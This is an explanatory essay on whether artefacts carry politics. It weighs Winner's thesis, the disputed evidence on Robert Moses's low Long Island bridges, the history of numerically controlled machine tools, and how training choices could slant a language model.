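# Whether Technologies Have Political Orders Built Into Them

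## What it means to say that a technology is political

The central question in the politics of technology, a subject in philosophy, sociology and history, is whether the design of a bridge, a factory machine or a computer program can favour one way of arranging power among people over another, whatever its users intend. The American political theorist Langdon Winner gave the question its best-known form in a 1980 essay, and later writers still start from it. If designs can carry politics, a company's choice between two ways of training a chatbot deserves some of the attention that a new law gets; otherwise, the attention belongs on owners and users. Many people hold the neutrality thesis, the view that artefacts carry no values and only their users' purposes do. Ball (2026) complains in *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology* that this view persists despite decades of research against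 it.

An artefact is anything people have made for a purpose, including software. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within those arrangements. This definition covers much more than parties and elections. A factory has politics in this sense, since some people in it give orders and others take them. A political order is a lasting arrangement of who may do what and who decides. An ideology is a connected set of beliefs about how society should be arranged, and people can use it to justify a political order.

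Ideologies in engineering are often hard to spot because engineers do not state them. Reiber (2026), in *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects*, proposes asking which values a project's makers put first, which obstacles they accept as real, and how they plan to get from the present world to the one they want. Reiber applies these questions to Mechanism Design for Social Good, a research programme that uses algorithms and market rules to address problems such as housing and hiring. Its founders prize efficiency and access to opportunity. They take self-interested behaviour and existing markets as given, and they rely more on new technical systems than on collective action to bring improvement. On this reading, much of the ideology lies in what the researchers treat as fixed. However, the method deals with a project's stated aims,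 so it does not show whether a finished artefact carries its planners' ideology.

An artefact encodes an order or an ideology when its design makes its normal working favour that order or ideology, whether or not anyone intended this. Winner cites disabled Americans who pointed out in the 1970s that many buses, buildings and pavements kept them out of public life. He attributed those designs to long neglect but still counted them as political.

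Social alignment means bringing people's conduct or opinions into line with an order. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the phrase for something close to the reverse, bringing machines into line with society. They call an AI system directly aligned when its goals fit those of its operator, regardless of the harm to others, and socially aligned when its goals fit those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer who wants a résumé-screening program free of racial bias removes race from the data, but the program picks up race from names and addresses, which is a failure of direct alignment. In another, a social network's recommendation system holds users' attention as its operator wishes but increases political polarisation, which is a failure of social alignment. A dictator might regard a chatbot that taught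 a population to accept his claims as achieving social alignment, but it would fail Korinek and Balwit's definition.

### Two opposite views and some earlier critics

Winner places his position between two others. One is technological determinism, the idea that technology "develops as the sole result of an internal ...", in his words, and then moulds society to fit it. Each invention leads to the next by a technical logic that politics cannot alter. Few scholars accept the label, which people use mostly as an accusation, and a milder version treats technology as one important cause among several. Determinism is somewhat plausible over long periods, because armies and firms that refuse a more powerful machine tend to lose to those that adopt it. It is much less plausible over the few years in which a city plans a road, when people visibly choose between alternatives.

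The opposite view holds that only the social or economic system around a technology matters, never the technology itself. Freese (2026) gives a current version in *Technology does not contain its politics*, a short post about AI. The same capability, Freese argues, could shorten everyone's working hours or leave a few companies owning much of the economy's productive equipment, depending on who owns the systems, who governs them, who can inspect them and who can refuse them. Those are good questions, but the answers also involve design. Whether an outsider can inspect a system, for example, depends partly on how its makers built it. Winner grants that the social view corrects people who talk about the effects of "the computer" without asking who built it and why. But he objects to taking it literally, because someone who does so traces a machine back to the interests behind it and stops there,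 with an explanation that would serve equally well for a tax or a welfare policy.

Winner offers his theory as a complement to the social view. He argues that people with unequal power choose the features of technologies, and that those features then have effects that a study of the people alone would miss. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg later combined the study of specific designs and the public disputes they provoke with a critique of technological civilisation as a whole.

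The idea is older than Winner's essay. Winner traces it to nineteenth-century critics of industry such as the anarchist Peter Kropotkin and the designer and socialist William Morris. He notes that enthusiasts shared it too, praising the factory, the car and television in turn as forces for democracy. He takes the classic statement of the idea from Lewis Mumford, a historian and critic of cities. Lybeck's *The critical theory of Lewis Mumford* counts Mumford among the last great American public intellectuals.

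Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal power and that craftsmen or farmers direct themselves, even when they use machines. It is relatively weak but adapts and recovers well. Authoritarian technics began, in Mumford's account, around the fourth millennium BC, when kings combined invention and scientific observation with central command and organised thousands of labourers and soldiers into "human machines". These were enormously powerful but fragile, because they broke down when a link in the chain of command was missing and because the people in them sometimes disobeyed. Mumford thought automation had removed this weakness. He also thought modern authoritarian technics won consent through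 a "magnificent bribe", which offers everyone food, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities few people had enjoyed before, provided they ask for nothing the system does not supply.

Mumford called this a warning, not a prediction, and admitted that other scholars had yet to criticise his interpretations rigorously. His thesis is hard to test because he classifies whole systems of production and does not show whether a factory built differently would have had different effects. Winner examined particular pieces of hardware, whose designs can be compared with the alternatives their makers did not choose.

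### The argument in five premises

The argument that a state or a company can make people conform by building its politics into a technology has five premises.

1. Among the designs that would work, some favour certain people or ideas before anyone uses them. Winner writes of consequences "logically and temporally prior to any of its professed uses". The premise needs real alternatives. A utility company that has won permission for a power line, for instance, must still settle the route and the design of the towers, and people fight over both. If only one design works, or if all the workable designs treat everybody alike, the designers have no political choice to make and the argument stops here.

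2. The effect belongs to the design and not only to its users. The natural test is to change the design, keep the users and their circumstances the same, and see whether the outcome changes. Circumstances may still matter: Robert Moses's low bridges on Long Island, the standard example, could keep poor people off a parkway only where poor people travelled by bus. But if the same people would have produced the same result with any design, reformers should leave the artefact alone and turn to its owners and users.

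3. States or companies can choose designs that carry their ideology. To do so they need to foresee what a design will do, and they need enough control to get it built. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and they state that the document directly shapes the models' behaviour. They concede that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions", and also that training may miss its aim. If this premise is false, artefacts can still favour some people over others, as inaccessible buildings do, but only through accident, habit or neglect. Nobody could use design as an instrument of rule.

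4. Such designs change what people do or believe. Winner wrote mainly about conduct: how people work, travel, communicate and consume. If neither conduct nor belief changes, an inspector could find the slant in the artefact and no trace of it in society. There would be encoding without social alignment.

5. The effect survives attempts to correct it. Winner argues that people have the widest choice when they first introduce a technique, and that equipment, investment and habit then fix the early decisions, much as a founding law binds later generations. Entrenchment is the usual name for this process. His own example of disability points the other way, since by 1980 Americans were already redesigning and rebuilding many of the things that had shut disabled people out. If complaints and revisions reliably undo a slant, built-in politics is real but temporary, and a poor means of keeping an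 order in place.

How hard each premise is to establish depends on the artefact. A wall changes where people walk without persuading anyone, and it is expensive to move, so a critic can easily show that it affects conduct and is lasting. It is more likely to be hard to show that the builder intended the effect. For a chatbot, the difficulties are nearly reversed. A developer may publish its intentions, but a slanted answer matters only if readers accept it, and the developer can release a new version within months.

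Some writers make a stronger claim, that certain technologies require one kind of rule, or fit much better with it, whatever their detailed design. Winner calls these inherently political technologies. The usual examples are Friedrich Engels's account of factory discipline and Winner's own account of the atom bomb. The five-premise argument applies only to flexible technologies, where somebody can choose among workable designs. An inherently political technology offers no such choice, so the decision that matters is whether to adopt it at all. Whether nuclear weapons, or any other technology, require a particular regime therefore has no bearing on whether a company can tilt a chatbot towards its own views. Winner believes that both kinds of technology exist, and that a single transport or communication system may have both flexible and intractable parts.

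### How developers train a language model

Much of the newest evidence on these premises concerns large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Nobody writes the models' answers line by line, so how a designer's choices affect them needs some explanation.

Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and adjust how much comes from each kind of source. They then pretrain the model, which repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). After a wrong prediction, the training program slightly changes the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make a better prediction more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this stage produces a base model with a broad range of information. A base model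 continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

Post-training adjusts the base model to answer in the way the developer wants. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples of good answers to imitate. In preference tuning, they supply pairs of answers and train the model towards the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human raters' preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a calculation is correct. Finally, they add other software around the model, which may include a filter that blocks certain questions or replies.

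A political slant could enter at any of these points. Training text drawn heavily from one country's newspapers exposes the model more to that country's assumptions. The people who write the example answers decide what counts as a good reply about taxation or abortion, and raters may reward opinions they share.

The training stages differ greatly in size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data and saved versions from each stage for the family of models described in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Post-training used 45 billion, less than a hundredth as much, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). For the larger, 32-billion-weight model, pretraining and two short stages after it took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The amount of data is a poor guide to its influence,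 though, because a few thousand examples of how to handle a political question could set the tone of every later reply on politics, while much of the pretraining text has nothing to do with the subject.

After release, developers gather feedback from users and revise the system, often by further fine-tuning, which is cheaper than repeating pretraining. A slant from the pretraining text may therefore outlast one from post-training, but only evidence from particular models can show whether it does.

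Such evidence is easier to get for some models than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how companies develop most of the leading systems, so outsiders usually have to infer a slant from the answers alone. Researchers can examine open models more closely. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models from four developers with their post-trained versions. For three of the six, the developers had also released a version saved after each step of post-training, so a researcher who finds a slant in the finished model can check whether the base model already had it and, if not, after which step it appeared.

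## Robert Moses's low bridges: the best-known example and its evidence

Robert Moses ran much of the public building in and around New York from the 1920s to the 1960s without ever winning an election. His early projects included Jones Beach, a seaside state park, and the parkways that took motorists across Long Island to reach it. Parkways are landscaped roads for pleasure driving. Many of the bridges that carry local roads over these parkways are strikingly low. Winner opened his case with them in 1980, noting that some leave as little as nine feet (2.74 metres) of clearance at the kerb.

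According to Winner, Moses had some two hundred bridges built to specifications that would discourage twelve-foot (3.66-metre) buses. White people with cars could use the parkways, but poor and Black people, who mostly travelled by public transport, could not, which made it harder for them to reach Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the park. Winner attributes the low bridges to class bias and racial prejudice, relying on Robert Caro, whose 1974 biography, *The Power Broker*, made Moses notorious.

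In this version of the story, the case meets nearly every premise of the argument about built-in politics. Moses could have built higher bridges, the low ones obstruct buses without anyone having to act, and they have outlasted him. But the story combines several claims that could be true or false independently. Moses may have intended an exclusion that failed. The bridges may have blocked buses that the law had already banned, and people may have stayed away from the beach for reasons that had little to do with the bridges or the law.

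### Caro's two witnesses

Winner relied on Caro for the history. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Joerges (1999) traced Caro's account to two interviews conducted decades after Moses began the parkways in 1924. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses from early on. Caro reports that Moses told Shapiro to build the bridges too low for buses. Shapiro also remarked that legislation can be changed but a bridge cannot. If Moses reasoned the same way, he had a motive for building low bridges even while a law kept buses off the parkways, because a later government might repeal it.

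The other interview was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner on Long Island. Koppelman told Caro that while driving along a parkway he noticed how low one bridge seemed. He measured the next one against his arm, then bought a yardstick and found that another stood eleven feet (3.35 metres) above the kerb, where he had expected about fourteen. He immediately concluded that Moses had meant to keep buses out permanently. But Koppelman had not been present at any decision and inferred the motive from the height, so Shapiro is Caro's only direct witness to what Moses wanted.

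Shapiro's evidence comes from long conversations with Caro, not a stray remark. Moynihan reports in *Caro exhibition shows meticulous research behind a masterpiece* that the two men talked for 100 hours, and the New-York Historical Society exhibited Caro's notes of those conversations in 2024. According to Katzive (2024), the notes cover both the low bridges and a practice of steering the Poverty Program's youth trips to beaches on the island's north shore. "We don't offer [Jones Beach]," Shapiro told Caro. That practice must date from the 1960s, when the federal government began its anti-poverty programmes, so it is weak evidence about bridges from the 1920s. It may also have had an innocent reason. One reader of Katzive's article pointed out that the northern beaches have gentler water, which suits children who cannot swim.

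The notes confirm that Shapiro told the story, though from memory after more than forty years. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive. He also reports a conversation with Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York at Columbia University, who had several generations of students check episodes in Caro's book and thought many of the episodes doubtful or slanted. The account of a single witness with first-hand knowledge is still evidence, but a historian would want a memo or a specification from the time.

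### The ban on buses

Moses's parkways were closed to buses anyway. Joerges points out that American park authorities routinely barred trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles from parkways. Timothy Davis, a specialist in scenic roads who corresponded with Joerges, dates the practice to the nineteenth century, when planners thought of a parkway as a long, thin park with a carriage drive through it. They kept out heavy wagons and nearly all horse-drawn omnibuses, which damaged the surface and spoiled the retreat from the city. Later planners extended the rule to trucks and motor buses. Joerges knew of only one exception at the time, the road from Washington to George Washington's home at Mount Vernon. It was opened to buses after a long dispute, partly because many visitors to the national shrine arrived in Washington by train and had no car. Joerges concludes that Moses could hardly have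 admitted buses even if he had wanted to.

If Moses had built every bridge fourteen feet high, the ban would still have kept buses off the parkways, and a family without a car would have been no closer to reaching the beach by that road. If the state had instead repealed the ban and left the bridges alone, they would still have blocked tall buses. Either barrier was enough to stop tall buses, so the bridges could make a difference only after the ban was gone.

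Shapiro's remark about legislation fits this arrangement well, since it describes the bridge as a safeguard against repeal. But the law is still in force. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, describes the parkways' physical constraint as enforcing a legal restriction on commercial vehicles. Because that restriction has never been lifted, nobody can observe how the low bridges alone would affect bus travel.

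Joerges's point weakens Winner's example, but it doesn't make the parkways politically neutral. A rule that admits private cars and excludes buses favours people who own cars, even if the people who wrote it thought only of scenery. Davis notes that by the 1920s working-class families could afford cheap new and second-hand cars, which made parkways much more democratic than they had been in the age of carriages. The rule still disadvantaged people without cars, much as inaccessible buildings disadvantaged disabled people. Unlike the buildings, however, the parkways could have been opened to these people by changing a regulation, at least for buses low enough to fit under the bridges.

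### How low the bridges are

The low bridges on Long Island are evidence about Moses in particular only if other parkways had higher ones. In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, published a comparison of clearances for the 20 original bridges and overpasses on the Southern State Parkway, which Moses planned in 1925 to improve access to Jones Beach, and for 20 structures on other parkways of the time, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. The Southern State bridges averaged 107.6 inches (2.73 metres) on the eastbound side, and four of them were under eight feet (2.44 metres), as NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports. Campanella's averages for the Hutchinson River and Saw Mill River parkways, both in Westchester County north of the city, were about 3.08 and 3.13 metres.

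| Parkway | Average clearance | Shortfall for a twelve-foot bus (3.66 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Southern State, eastbound | 2.73 m | 0.93 m |
| Hutchinson River | 3.08 m | 0.58 m |
| Saw Mill River | 3.13 m | 0.53 m |

The Southern State bridges are 35 to 40 centimetres lower on average than those on the two Westchester roads. Campanella also found that Moses's bridges were copies of earlier Westchester designs. A builder who copies a design but makes it much lower presumably has a reason, so the difference is evidence that somebody chose the height. It doesn't show that the difference kept anybody out, because a twelve-foot bus is more than half a metre too tall for the average bridge on all three roads. Exact copies of the Westchester bridges would also have stopped it.

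This conclusion depends on how tall the buses were, and the available figures are poor. None comes from measuring a bus of the 1920s. Winner gives twelve feet, and Caro, in a passage on the Henry Hudson Parkway in the city, gives exactly thirteen. Urban Residue's *Robert Moses and Buses at the Beach* (2014), a blog post by a sceptic, replies that buses have used the Holland Tunnel under the Hudson River for decades, although its clearance is eleven feet six inches (3.51 metres). This shows that not all buses were thirteen feet tall, but it sets only an upper limit on the height of those that used the tunnel.

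The clearance also depends on where it is measured, because many of these bridges are arches, which are higher over the middle of the road than at the kerb. NYC Urbanism doesn't say where Campanella's average was measured, but it was probably at the kerb, since the figure is so close to Winner's nine feet "at the curb". Caro gives the height of the Henry Hudson bridges as thirteen feet at the highest point and eleven at the kerb, a difference of 61 centimetres. If the older arches rose by the same amount, the middle of an average bridge would be about 3.34 metres high on the Southern State and about 3.7 metres high on the Westchester roads. A twelve-foot bus would then have had between 3 and 8 centimetres of clearance in Westchester, too little to pass safely. A bus 3.4 metres tall could have passed down the middle of the road there but would have hit the average Southern State bridge.

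That estimate is rough. The corners of a bus's roof would hit an arch before its centre did, and the lowest bridge on a route, not the average one, determines whether a bus can get through. Decades of resurfacing may also have changed the clearances since the 1920s. Still, the extra lowness is irrelevant to exclusion only if the buses were about as tall as Winner thought. If they were shorter, it could have blocked buses that would have fit under bridges of the Westchester design, though the legal ban would still have applied.

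The measurements are stronger evidence against Koppelman's inference. The bridge that convinced him was eleven feet (3.35 metres) high at the kerb, which is higher than Campanella's average for either Westchester parkway. This is true whether Campanella measured at the kerb or in the middle, since an arch is never taller at its edge. If Koppelman had measured the bridges in Westchester, he would have found some as low as the one that convinced him.

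The bridges clearly obstruct tall vehicles. Caro records buses that lost their roofs trying to pass under them, and Ein Habar cites newspaper reports of a coach full of students that hit a Southern State overpass in April 2018, injuring dozens of people. In both cases, the drivers were on roads closed to their vehicles.

### What Moses wanted

Moses may have wanted to keep buses off the parkways, and he may also have wanted to keep poor or Black people away from Jones Beach. He could have had the first aim simply because he preferred quiet roads. Even careful measurements of the bridges' heights cannot show which of these aims he had.

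Jackson denies that the bridges served either aim. "Caro is wrong," he told the *Washington Post*, as the historian Vincent Cannato recounts in *City Journal*. Jackson relied on Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges, who said that cost determined their height. American engineers similarly told Joerges that commercial traffic could not use the road anyway, and that Long Island had good enough transport that nobody could justify the considerable expense of raising the bridges.

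This explains why a parkway would have low bridges, but it doesn't explain as well why Moses's were lower than the Westchester bridges his designers copied, since the Westchester authorities had budgets too. Terrain could account for some of the gap, because much of southern Long Island is flat, and on flat land a builder who wants more headroom must put the crossing road on embankments or dig out the parkway. Construction cost records for individual bridges might show whether the savings were large enough to matter. Without them, we have incompatible accounts of the same decision from two men in Moses's own organisation, Shapiro and Vollmer.

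Joerges also offers an aesthetic explanation for the low bridges. Moses took great care to fit each bridge into its surroundings, as part of an artfully arranged countryside for motorists. Joerges also thinks that Moses saw railways and commercial roads as destroying the Long Island he loved. If so, his veto of the railway branch to Jones Beach, which Caro treats as a sign of prejudice, could have been an attempt at conservation, though it would have kept the same people away whatever the motive.

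There is good evidence that Moses held many of these people in contempt. Joerges, who is hardly hostile to him, quotes Frances Perkins, an old friend of Moses who became US labour secretary, recalling that he thought of the common people as "lousy, dirty people, throwing bottles all over Jones Beach." Gutman (2008) describes how Moses in 1938 gutted an amendment to the New York constitution that would have let the state fight racial discrimination by private companies. This is hard to reconcile with Joerges's statement that Moses was a racist only in the way most of the East Coast establishment was, and never pursued explicitly racist schemes. According to Caro, Moses also required buses entering state parks to have permits, which groups of Black visitors found very hard to get.

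Other evidence counts against the claim that Moses wanted to keep bus passengers off the beaches. Urban Residue points to the bus terminal he built at Orchard Beach, a city beach in the Bronx. Caro does not mention the terminal in his nearly three pages on the beach's development. Jones Beach itself has a similar terminal. Moses would not have built terminals for bus passengers if he had been determined to keep them away, though he might have accepted them at one beach and discouraged them at another.

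Moses quite likely intended to keep buses off the parkways, which fits the legal ban, Shapiro's recollection and the difference Campanella found. Given his opinions, he could plausibly also have intended to use the bridges against poor or Black visitors, but that claim rests on what Shapiro remembered. NYC Urbanism concludes from much the same evidence, plus the railway veto, that Moses "likely" lowered the bridges for this purpose. Cannato considers the case unproved. They disagree mostly about how far to trust one elderly engineer's memory, and Cannato's caution seems right about the bridges themselves.

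### Who could reach Jones Beach

The parkways were not the only way to the beach, though many retellings suggest they were. Joerges quotes one from a leading German sociology journal, in which Moses made certain that New Yorkers had no other route. Winner did not make this claim. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and buses used a fairly dense network of ordinary roads that ran beside and across the parkways. A timetable for the summer of 1937, North Shore Bus Co.'s *Jones Beach State Park* (1937), lists services to the beach from Flushing, in the New York borough of Queens, and from four places further out on Long Island, including Hempstead and Mineola. Cannato says there were several routes a day from Flushing.

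The timetable disproves the popular version of the story but is only weak evidence against Caro's. Caro had written that buses had to take local roads, which made the trip "discouragingly long and arduous". A list of departures cannot settle whether he was right. That would require the journey times by bus and by car, the fares, and some idea of how many people gave up. Cost did deter people from some beaches. In 1951 Moses himself told the mayor that an 80-cent one-way fare was a "major deterrent" to using beach facilities and pushed low-income families to Coney Island, which was badly overcrowded.

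The railway veto probably had more effect than the bridges. A branch line would have taken passengers from the city to the park, and parkway regulations would not have applied to it. Winner mentions the veto in a single sentence as an extra precaution, but it is the only measure in the story that removed a route people without cars could lawfully have used. It was also an ordinary exercise of official power that did not work through any built artefact.

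The story is also inaccurate about whom the obstacles affected. Cannato notes that fewer than 5 per cent of New Yorkers were Black in 1930 and the city's Latino population was negligible, so most people who wanted to go to the beach and had no car were white and working-class. A barrier against buses at that date was mainly a barrier of class, although it may have affected Black residents disproportionately. The permit rule, if Caro describes it correctly, was aimed directly at Black residents.

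Jones Beach nevertheless stayed largely white. Joerges takes this as a sign that the bridges explain little, since Black visitors could get there by many routes and still did not come. He adds that few poor Black people seemed to go there even in the 1990s, when many more of them drove, although he admits that his correspondents' reports of this may be impressionistic. Neither he nor Winner gives counts of visitors by race, income or means of travel. It seems safe to say that Jones Beach was harder to reach without a car, and that the bridges contributed little to this while the ban was in force.

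### Whether a doubtful story can still teach

Joerges's article also examined how the bridge story changed as people retold it. He compared the process to a game of Chinese whispers, in which each player passes on a slightly different sentence. In the German retelling, Moses was an architect, the bridges dated from the 1930s, and Winner was said to have discovered them himself. By 1998 a citation index of journals had recorded 151 references to Winner's essay or the book that reprinted it. Joerges called the story a parable, a tale that carries a moral and persuades because it seems to be history.

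The sociologists Woolgar and Cooper answered Joerges in the same issue of the journal with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999). They objected that he wrote as though research could settle what Moses had intended, but they did not defend Winner's facts. They described the story as an urban legend, "a dynamic, shifting and essentially inconcludeable narrative" that would survive any debunking. They also argued that Winner's example had itself been "deliberately designed to prevent the passage of interpretivist arguments", meaning arguments that what an artefact does depends on how people interpret it.

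In his rejoinder, *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) denied that he had set out to prove Winner wrong. He wrote that he had carefully chosen sources sympathetic to Moses and that his own version could be told differently too. This is hard to reconcile with his first article, which calls Winner's story "counterfactual" and the bridges "quite innocent". He also conceded more than he needed to, because although Moses's private motives may be beyond recovery, the ban on buses and the other roads to the beach are on record however the story is told.

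Joerges also disagreed with Woolgar and Cooper about whether the story would last. He thought that urban legends lack authors and documents, whereas this story had both. He saw it as a teaching device for people who believed that planners can control society through buildings, and he expected citations to fall as that belief lost ground. Woolgar and Cooper's account implied that the story would keep spreading. It has not disappeared. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a paper on attacks against AI systems, opens with the bridges as Winner's illustration of how design can rule out possibilities. In 2021 the US transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, told reporters of an underpass too low for a bus taking mostly Black and Puerto Rican children to a beach. The *Washington Post* first defended him, but its fact-checker withdrew the defence after several historians urged caution.

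Even if the story is untrue, it can explain how a structure can exclude people, because anyone can see that a low bridge stops a tall bus. Showing that officials have used structures in this way requires a real case, and Moses's motive is the least certain part of this one. The story may also misdirect attention. Joerges thought it let a generation of planners shift their guilt onto one man, and History News Network's *Robert Moses is Dead* argues that treating Moses as a bogeyman keeps planners from understanding racism.

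Winner saw some of this danger. He admitted that his first examples seemed "almost conspiratorial" and moved on to designs that harmed people without any plot. He later told Joerges, "My point is not explanatory, it is about political choices." But people need a correct explanation to choose well. A reformer in 1930 who wanted to open Jones Beach to families without cars would have needed to get the bus ban repealed or the railway branch built, because raising the bridges alone would have achieved nothing.

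## Machines that shift power at work, with and without intent

Cyrus McCormick II's motives are better documented than Moses's, which historians dispute partly because only one witness described them. In the mid-1880s McCormick spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his Chicago factory, which made grain reapers. The skilled workers who prepared the factory's moulds for casting metal had organised a local branch of the National Union of Iron Molders. McCormick saw the machines, which unskilled workers could run, as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men". Winner, who takes the story from the historian Robert Ozanne, adds that the machines made worse castings than the old process and at a higher cost. The company stopped using them after three years, by which time it had destroyed the union.

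The poor castings don't prove much on their own. The machines were largely untested, so a manager who cared only about efficiency might have bought them and regretted it. Having spent half a million dollars, the company also had reason to keep trying for three years despite the bad castings. McCormick's own words are the best evidence that he wanted to break the union. How much the machines helped him do it is less clear, because the Chicago police were suppressing the labour movement in the same years. A comparison with foundries that fought the same union using ordinary equipment would show whether he needed the machines.

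Nothing in Winner's account suggests that McCormick preferred one design of moulding machine to another. He decided to buy the machines and get rid of the moulders. An employer on good terms with the union could have bought the same machines and taught the moulders to run them. The machines also did not preserve the result, since the company stopped using them once the union had gone.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

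Machine tools are a better case for studying design, because engineers developed two ways of automating them at about the same time. A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts surplus metal from a block to shape a part. A machinist traditionally worked it with cranks and levers, judging the cut by hand, ear and eye. Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, explains that factories use these tools mainly for small batches of varied parts. An automatic machine tool therefore has to follow stored instructions and accept new ones easily. Engineers could adapt wartime gun-aiming equipment to turn stored signals into movement, but storing a machinist's knowledge was harder.

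General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback, a way to automate machine tools, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part in the usual way while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat the movements and produce another part. The machinist still decided how fast to cut and in what order, and the company still needed a machinist to make the first copy of each new kind of part.

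Numerical control began with John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, who sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first machine in 1952. A programmer uses the blueprint to describe the part mathematically, then works out the path of the cutting tool along up to five axes, the separate directions in which the tool or the metal can move or turn. The programmer breaks this path into hundreds or thousands of small instructions and puts them on tape as a numerical code, which the machine's controls convert into electrical signals. In principle, the machinist only loads the metal and presses the start and stop buttons, and office staff hold the knowledge of how to make the part.

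According to Noble, record-playback and numerical control could both make parts accurate to a thousandth of an inch, because accuracy is limited by the machine itself, not the signals that drive it. Small shops could have used record-playback without programmers or computers. Yet manufacturers dropped it, and Noble thinks one reason was that managers wanted to control the work. "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do," one visitor told General Electric after a demonstration. A consulting engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds and output, whereas numerical control gave that control to management.

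Managers had long wanted this. Machinists deliberately limited their output, which they called pacing, to protect their piece rates, to make work last when they feared layoffs, or to show hostility to the company. General Electric's engineers secretly began their automation project soon after machinists led the 1946 strike, the biggest in the company's history.

### Why numerical control won

Noble says he stresses control because other accounts leave it out, but he lists several practical reasons too. The Air Force wanted complex parts that had to be cut on four or five axes, which neither record-playback nor a machinist working by hand could manage. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the templates and fittings that guide the cutter and hold the metal.

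The military also spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Up to 1953, only one machine-tool builder had been interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 the Air Force committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than 100 of the machines in its suppliers' factories, when only one complete machine existed, in the laboratory at MIT. That offer gave manufacturers little reason to develop a cheaper rival.

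The Air Force also shaped the software. It wanted one programming language that every contractor could use and that could handle five axes, so that production could move between factories in wartime. It pushed the industry to adopt APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), which MIT had begun developing in 1956. APT needed a large computer and programmers who were good at mathematics. Aircraft companies could afford both because the Air Force covered their costs, but most small firms could not. Noble believes that the standard held back simpler languages for a decade. The design therefore favoured large firms over small ones, as well as managers over machinists, although the Air Force does not seem to have wanted to harm small firms.

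Hamilton's (1997) thesis on automation in post-war Britain, *Continuous Path*, argues that technical and economic reasons were enough to explain the adoption of numerical control. A machinist can control at most three axes at once, so a recording of a machinist's work can't contain more. Skilled machinists' wages had been rising for thirty years, and customers wanted increasingly complex parts. In Hamilton's view, the prospect of more control for managers "merely added appeal to an already compelling technology". His British cases support him to some extent. The electronics company Ferranti began its project in 1952 because it could not find enough skilled machinists near Edinburgh, and British firms went on developing numerical control without having to follow the Air Force's standard.

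Hamilton also uses a 1963 survey of British factories that had installed numerical control. In each of the 17 jobs he tabulates, numerical control cost between 19 and 87 per cent as much as the factory's conventional method. These figures explain why a company would automate, but not why it would choose numerical control over record-playback, because the survey did not compare the two. The figures also came from the companies that had bought the machines, and Noble warns that people who want new equipment tend to produce optimistic figures for it.

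Record-playback's limit of three axes is a better argument for numerical control, but it applies only to parts that need more than three. Aircraft makers could have used numerical control for wing sections while ordinary engineering firms used record-playback for simpler work. The Air Force's money is probably the main reason this did not happen. Noble's interviews are strong evidence that managers also liked the power numerical control gave them over workers, but the choice would have been much the same if they had not cared about that power.

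Noble expanded his argument in a 1984 book, *Forces of Production*. Most academic reviews were favourable, according to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*. But the labour historian David Brody called Noble's approach dogmatic and said that the military and industry had wanted different things. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, praised the research but complained that Noble neglected economic explanations and was careless about chronology.

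### What managers got

Numerical control did not give managers as much control over the workshop as some had hoped. Cutting tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone had to watch the machine and make corrections. Noble reports that many companies put unskilled people on the new machines and soon realized this was a mistake. Machinists also continued to limit the pace of their work. The machines had dials for adjusting the cutting speed, and in many shops operators set them all at 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by having programs written to run at 130 per cent. Others locked the dials, then found that operators could not make the corrections needed to produce good parts.

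A similar dispute appeared in The New York Review of Books in 1984. B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die software company in Michigan, wrote that small workshops owned about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines, and that he had never seen one succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book there, replied with a 1983 industry survey showing that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of the machines. Kuttner seems to have been wrong about who owned the machines, but Fallows also thought that Noble had overstated the damage to workers' skills.

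Better evidence about jobs comes from the period after the 1970s, when manufacturers put small computers into the machines' controls. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, studied seven American metalworking industries. They estimated each industry's exposure to the new machines from the kinds of tools it had used in 1958 and how quickly foreign manufacturers later computerised each kind. Employment rose in the more exposed industries. Graduates gained jobs and less educated workers lost them, which fits Noble's account of knowledge moving from the workshop to the office. But union employment grew while non-union employment fell, the opposite of what McCormick had wanted from his machines.

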